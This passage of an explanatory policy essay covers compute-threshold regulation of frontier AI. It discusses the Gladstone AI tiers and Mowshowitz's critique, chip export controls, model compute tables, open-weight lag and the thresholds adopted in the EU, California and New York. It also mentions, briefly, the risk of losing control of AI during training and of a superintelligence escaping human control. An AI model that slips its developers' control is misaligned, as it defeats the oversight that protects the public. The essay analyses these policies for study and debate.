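Recent experience supports the worry about bad regulation. According to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026), the United States now has essentially a licensing regime for frontier models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, criticizes the government for treating Anthropic's Fable 5 very differently from an OpenAI model with similar capabilities. The government later lifted its restrictions on Fable without explaining why. FAISA would be open to the same abuse because the action plan would give it broad freedom to set its own rules. Requiring FAISA to publish its reasons would help, as would a right of appeal.

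Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that waiting would lead to worse rules. He argued that if dangerous models spread widely, a frightened government would regulate every device that could run or modify them, which would be far more intrusive than supervising a few large data centres.

### Chips, allies and China

Gladstone AI considered control of advanced chips perhaps the most important safeguard, because a government cannot take back hardware once it has spread. According to TIME, Gladstone suggested tying export licences to on-chip technology that could reveal whether a buyer was using the chips in a large training run. The United States could then detect a forbidden run in another country without relying on the developer's word. But the company also warned that excessive controls could strengthen foreign chipmakers and reduce American influence over the supply chain. For a similar reason,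 it did not recommend more intrusive monitoring.

The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a later US draft rule, from March 2026, that would have required permission for almost all exports of AI chips. The process would have depended on how much computing power the buyer wanted, and some buyers might have had to accept site visits by US officials. An analysis from Fudan University reports that the government withdrew the draft before formally issuing it. The draft would have sorted purchases by size, whereas Gladstone's tiers sort training runs, so a buyer could have complied with it and still trained a model that Gladstone's example would forbid.

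Gladstone AI hoped for a treaty that would apply FAISA's restrictions internationally. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and the United States and its allies would limit the spread of advanced AI technology through an AI Supply Chain Control Regime. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that technology built into chips offered new ways to verify such treaties, but the plan lists reliable verification among the problems still to be solved.

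Mowshowitz summed up the supply-chain proposal as "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee" and asked why China would sign the treaty. If China stayed out, strict compute limits would hold back the countries that obeyed them while Chinese labs kept training larger models. The allies could prevent this only by cutting off China's chip supply almost completely, and Mowshowitz doubted they could. China would want something in return for joining. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, promised countries without nuclear weapons access to civilian nuclear technology. Mowshowitz found no discussion of what China might need, or of what the allies would do if it refused. Shared fear of losing control of AI might be enough to persuade China to join, but its leaders would have to believe that the danger was real and that the Americans were obeying the same limits.

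## Whether the thresholds were too low, and how they have aged

Mowshowitz accepted the system of tiers but objected to the numbers. He suggested that the plan's supporters seek agreement on its structure while bargaining over the thresholds. Edouard Harris replied that the numbers were only examples, so the plan did not recommend those specific thresholds. But any law based on training compute needs a number, and the models released since 2024 show how hard it is to choose one.

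### Higher lines or lower ones

A ban at 10²⁵ FLOP would have stopped American developers from training models on the scale of GPT-4 and Gemini, which the public was already using. Mowshowitz thought a government would need much stronger evidence of danger before asking for that. He also thought the threshold for requiring developers to protect weights was too low. He expected a leak of GPT-3.5 to do little harm and to be mostly irrelevant within a year, because better alternatives would be available.

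He would have started Tier 2 at 10²⁴ FLOP and the weight-protection tier no lower than 10²⁵. In practice, he expected the weight-protection tier to start at 10²⁶, where a US executive order already required developers to report their training runs. He considered 10²⁷ the lowest realistic threshold for a ban and thought 10²⁸ more likely. These thresholds are 100 and 1,000 times the compute in the plan's example.

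Some of his readers disagreed. One thought that, because of algorithmic progress, a suitable threshold might already have to be low enough to rule out GPT-4, and expected compute rules to gain only a few years even then. Another expected a limit to push researchers towards training methods that need less compute, and cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Harris and colleagues had conceded, in the passage quoted by TIME, that compute controls might eventually become impractical.

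Both complaints can be correct. Mowshowitz was thinking mainly about models in use in 2024, and his readers mainly about later ones. A fixed threshold can be too low for the 2024 models and too high for the later ones.

### Later models in the example tiers

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute and a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Eight points on the index is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table sorts six models by the plan's example thresholds.

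| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score | Example tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June version) | June 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 122 | Tier 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | June 2024 | Open | 4.3 × 10²³ | 120 | Tier 2 by compute |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129 | Tier 4 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Tier 4 |
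| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Tier 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | Tier 3 |

Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no practical way to stop GPT-4-level models from becoming generally available. Four months later, Meta published Llama 3.1-405B, which scores higher than GPT-4 and was trained with nearly four times the compute threshold for the example ban.

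Many other developers soon crossed the same threshold. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and it could not confidently rule out another 22. Besides the frontier labs, the developers included Huawei, ByteDance, France's Mistral and the oil company Saudi Aramco. An American ban would have covered only some of them. The count is a year and a half old and treats all versions built on one large model as a single model, so the number is certainly higher now.

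The readers who worried about algorithmic progress were also right. Kimi K2.5 was trained with a little over a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores far above it. It scores about the same as Grok 4, which used 86 times as much compute as K2.5. The example tiers would have allowed Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, to train K2.5 with safeguards, but would have forbidden Grok 4 as too dangerous to develop. The illustrative cluster of 1,100 H100s would need 18 months to train GPT-4 and five months for a run the size of K2.5's.

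Gemma 2 9B is a more extreme case. It used about a fiftieth of GPT-4's training compute, and its score is within the margin of error of the June 2023 version's. The same cluster could complete a run of that size in 11 days. The plan's second route into Tier 3 would have narrowly captured the model, because Google reported a score of 71.3% on MMLU and the plan's example threshold was 70%. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat understates the compute needed, because Google trained Gemma partly to imitate a larger model, and the figure of 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP excludes the compute used for that model. A country that banned large models would also have fewer of them to imitate.

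Open-weight developers may also have entered the forbidden Tier 4 by now. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's K3 uses 104 billion of its weights to process each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so K3 would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. The same rule implies that Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 30 trillion. K3 therefore probably belongs in Tier 4, even though its training methods were about 2.5 times as efficient as those behind K2. Moonshot seems to have used the efficiency gain to train a stronger model rather than to reduce compute.

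It is harder to test whether a legal limit would speed up such savings. Chinese labs have worked under American chip controls since 2022 and have become very good at economising on compute, which fits the Goodhart objection. But companies with plenty of chips have economised too. OpenAI used about a sixth as much compute for GPT-5 as for GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier, and got a much better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that the big developers spend heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before they commit to a long run. A limit on the size of a single run would not restrict those experiments, so a lab could keep improving its methods while staying just below the limit.

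A ban starting at 10²⁷ FLOP, the lowest threshold Mowshowitz would have considered, might not have stopped any training runs so far. The largest run known to Epoch AI is still Grok 4's, at half that level. One of Mowshowitz's readers calculated in 2024 that Meta could reach 10²⁷ within a year by devoting half of its planned H100s to a single model, so the obstacle was apparently not a shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a developer should have passed 10²⁷ about five months after Grok 4 came out. One may have done so, but almost none of the 2026 models in Epoch AI's table have a compute figure, because developers no longer disclose enough to calculate one.

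Even the older figures are rough. Epoch AI labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. When it tested its method of inferring compute from test scores on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figure for GPT-4.5 rose from 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the 2025 list to 3.8 × 10²⁶ in the later table, a change that spans most of a tier. Errors of this size could not account for the gap between Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4. But a regulator could not enforce any of these thresholds from public information and would have to require developers to hand over their records.

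### Eighteen months of warning and a three-month lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, instead measured the gap in time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

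The plan's 18-month breakout timeline measures the length of a training run, while Raschka's three-month lag is the time between two releases by companies that were working in parallel. The short lag therefore doesn't show that the breakout timeline has shrunk. A company that needs 18 months to train its model and starts 15 months before its rival's release will finish only three months behind. The lag also starts when a closed model reaches the public, although its developer may have had it privately for some time.

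For someone who wants to misuse a model, however, the lag often matters more, because a downloaded model needs no training. Planners who wanted 18 months to prepare for each new level of ability would have had far less, whatever the rules on training.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the tests used, but all those cited here are well below 18 months. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open models had trailed by four months on average since January, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The difference suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than they would on new problems,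 so three months is probably near the low end.

### The thresholds that governments adopted

Governments wrote two of the disputed compute thresholds into their rules, but none used a threshold to forbid training.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Tell the Commerce Department about training plans, weight security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
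| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, maintain security | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Begins in January 2027 |

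The contrast is sharpest in the European Union, which set its threshold at the amount of compute where the plan's example would have forbidden development. An EU developer that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has to examine and secure it, and can then sell it or publish its weights. The developer can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute, while the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, or change the threshold itself. This flexibility partly answers the objection from algorithmic progress, because a model such as Kimi K2.5 does not necessarily escape the rules just because it took less compute to train. But somebody then has to judge how capable a model is, which compute thresholds were meant to avoid.

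The American order's threshold had hardly any practical effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before the release of xAI's Grok 3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used over 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI also projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The California and New York laws may therefore cover a fair number of models, though their strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company that made an unusually efficient model would fall below both the compute and revenue thresholds.

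California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. The law also requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting in 2027. This is weaker than FAISA's power to move the thresholds, because legislators would still have to act on the advice. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, whereas Harris and colleagues had prison terms in mind for the worst offences.

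### Allen's forecast and the events of June 2026

When TIME described the proposed training ban to Gregory Allen in March 2024, he called it "extremely unlikely to be adopted" by the US government. American policy at the time used compute thresholds to require more transparency, and he did not expect that to change "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz expected further shocks, and he suspected that a year or two earlier Allen would have said the same about the reporting threshold, which the government had since adopted.

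Allen has been right about the ban itself. By December 2026 the United States had not banned training above any level of compute, and for most of 2025 federal policy moved in the opposite direction. Europe and the two states took the approach he described, imposing disclosure and safety duties above a compute threshold.

He was less right about federal restraint in general. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement and selected models by cyber capabilities instead of training compute. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for three days. Anthropic restored both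 models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Whether this counts against Allen depends on what counts as a shock. A sudden improvement in what AI could do to computer systems might qualify, in which case his forecast allowed for the change. But the condition was so loose that almost any dramatic policy could fit it. His narrower prediction is more useful, and it has held even under a government willing to take a product off the market, because officials restricted finished models but not training.

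Harris and colleagues distrusted tests of finished models and preferred to stop a dangerous run before it began, under an act of Congress. The 2026 system instead depends on judging what a model can already do. A cyber trigger can catch an efficient model that no compute threshold would cover, but it applies only after the developer has trained the model, when the weights already exist and a spy could steal them. It also offers no protection against loss of control during training.

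If open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, withholding an American model gives defenders only about half a year to prepare before anyone can download an equivalent. The harm from releasing one is also uncertain. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September, listed in Epoch AI's collection, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Fable 5's launch. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary crime, but a survey of the public would probably miss an intrusion into a power company or a government network.

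### The Harrises' report on a superintelligence project

By then, Jeremie and Edouard Harris had moved on from the tiers. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (April 2025), they examined what it would take for the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in a government-backed programme like the Manhattan Project. They asked whether the government could protect such a project, without arguing that it should start one.

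The brothers kept much of their 2024 diagnosis. They still thought that the labs could not keep their secrets from China, that the AI hardware supply chain was vulnerable, and that developers did not know how to control a system smarter than themselves. They added the risk of physical sabotage, describing an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for at least six months. Many components of those data centres came from China. They concluded that data centres had to be designed for security from the start, because it would be very hard to add after construction.

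The remedy had changed a great deal. The 2024 plan would have had a regulator bar companies from training the most powerful models until there was good evidence that they were safe. In the 2025 report, the state might help build a far more powerful model, and the main task was to keep that model under control and out of Chinese hands. This also raised the question of who would command the finished system, which a ban would have postponed. The brothers wanted checks on that authority, because a few officials or executives with sole control of a superintelligence would have enormous power over everyone else.

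The two reports are compatible if the first describes what its authors would prefer and the second describes what to do if the race continues anyway. But the second gives up the extra time that was the main benefit of the Tier 4 ban. A well-guarded project can prevent theft of the model's weights and still be unable to control the model, and the brothers offered no proven way to solve that problem before the project succeeded.
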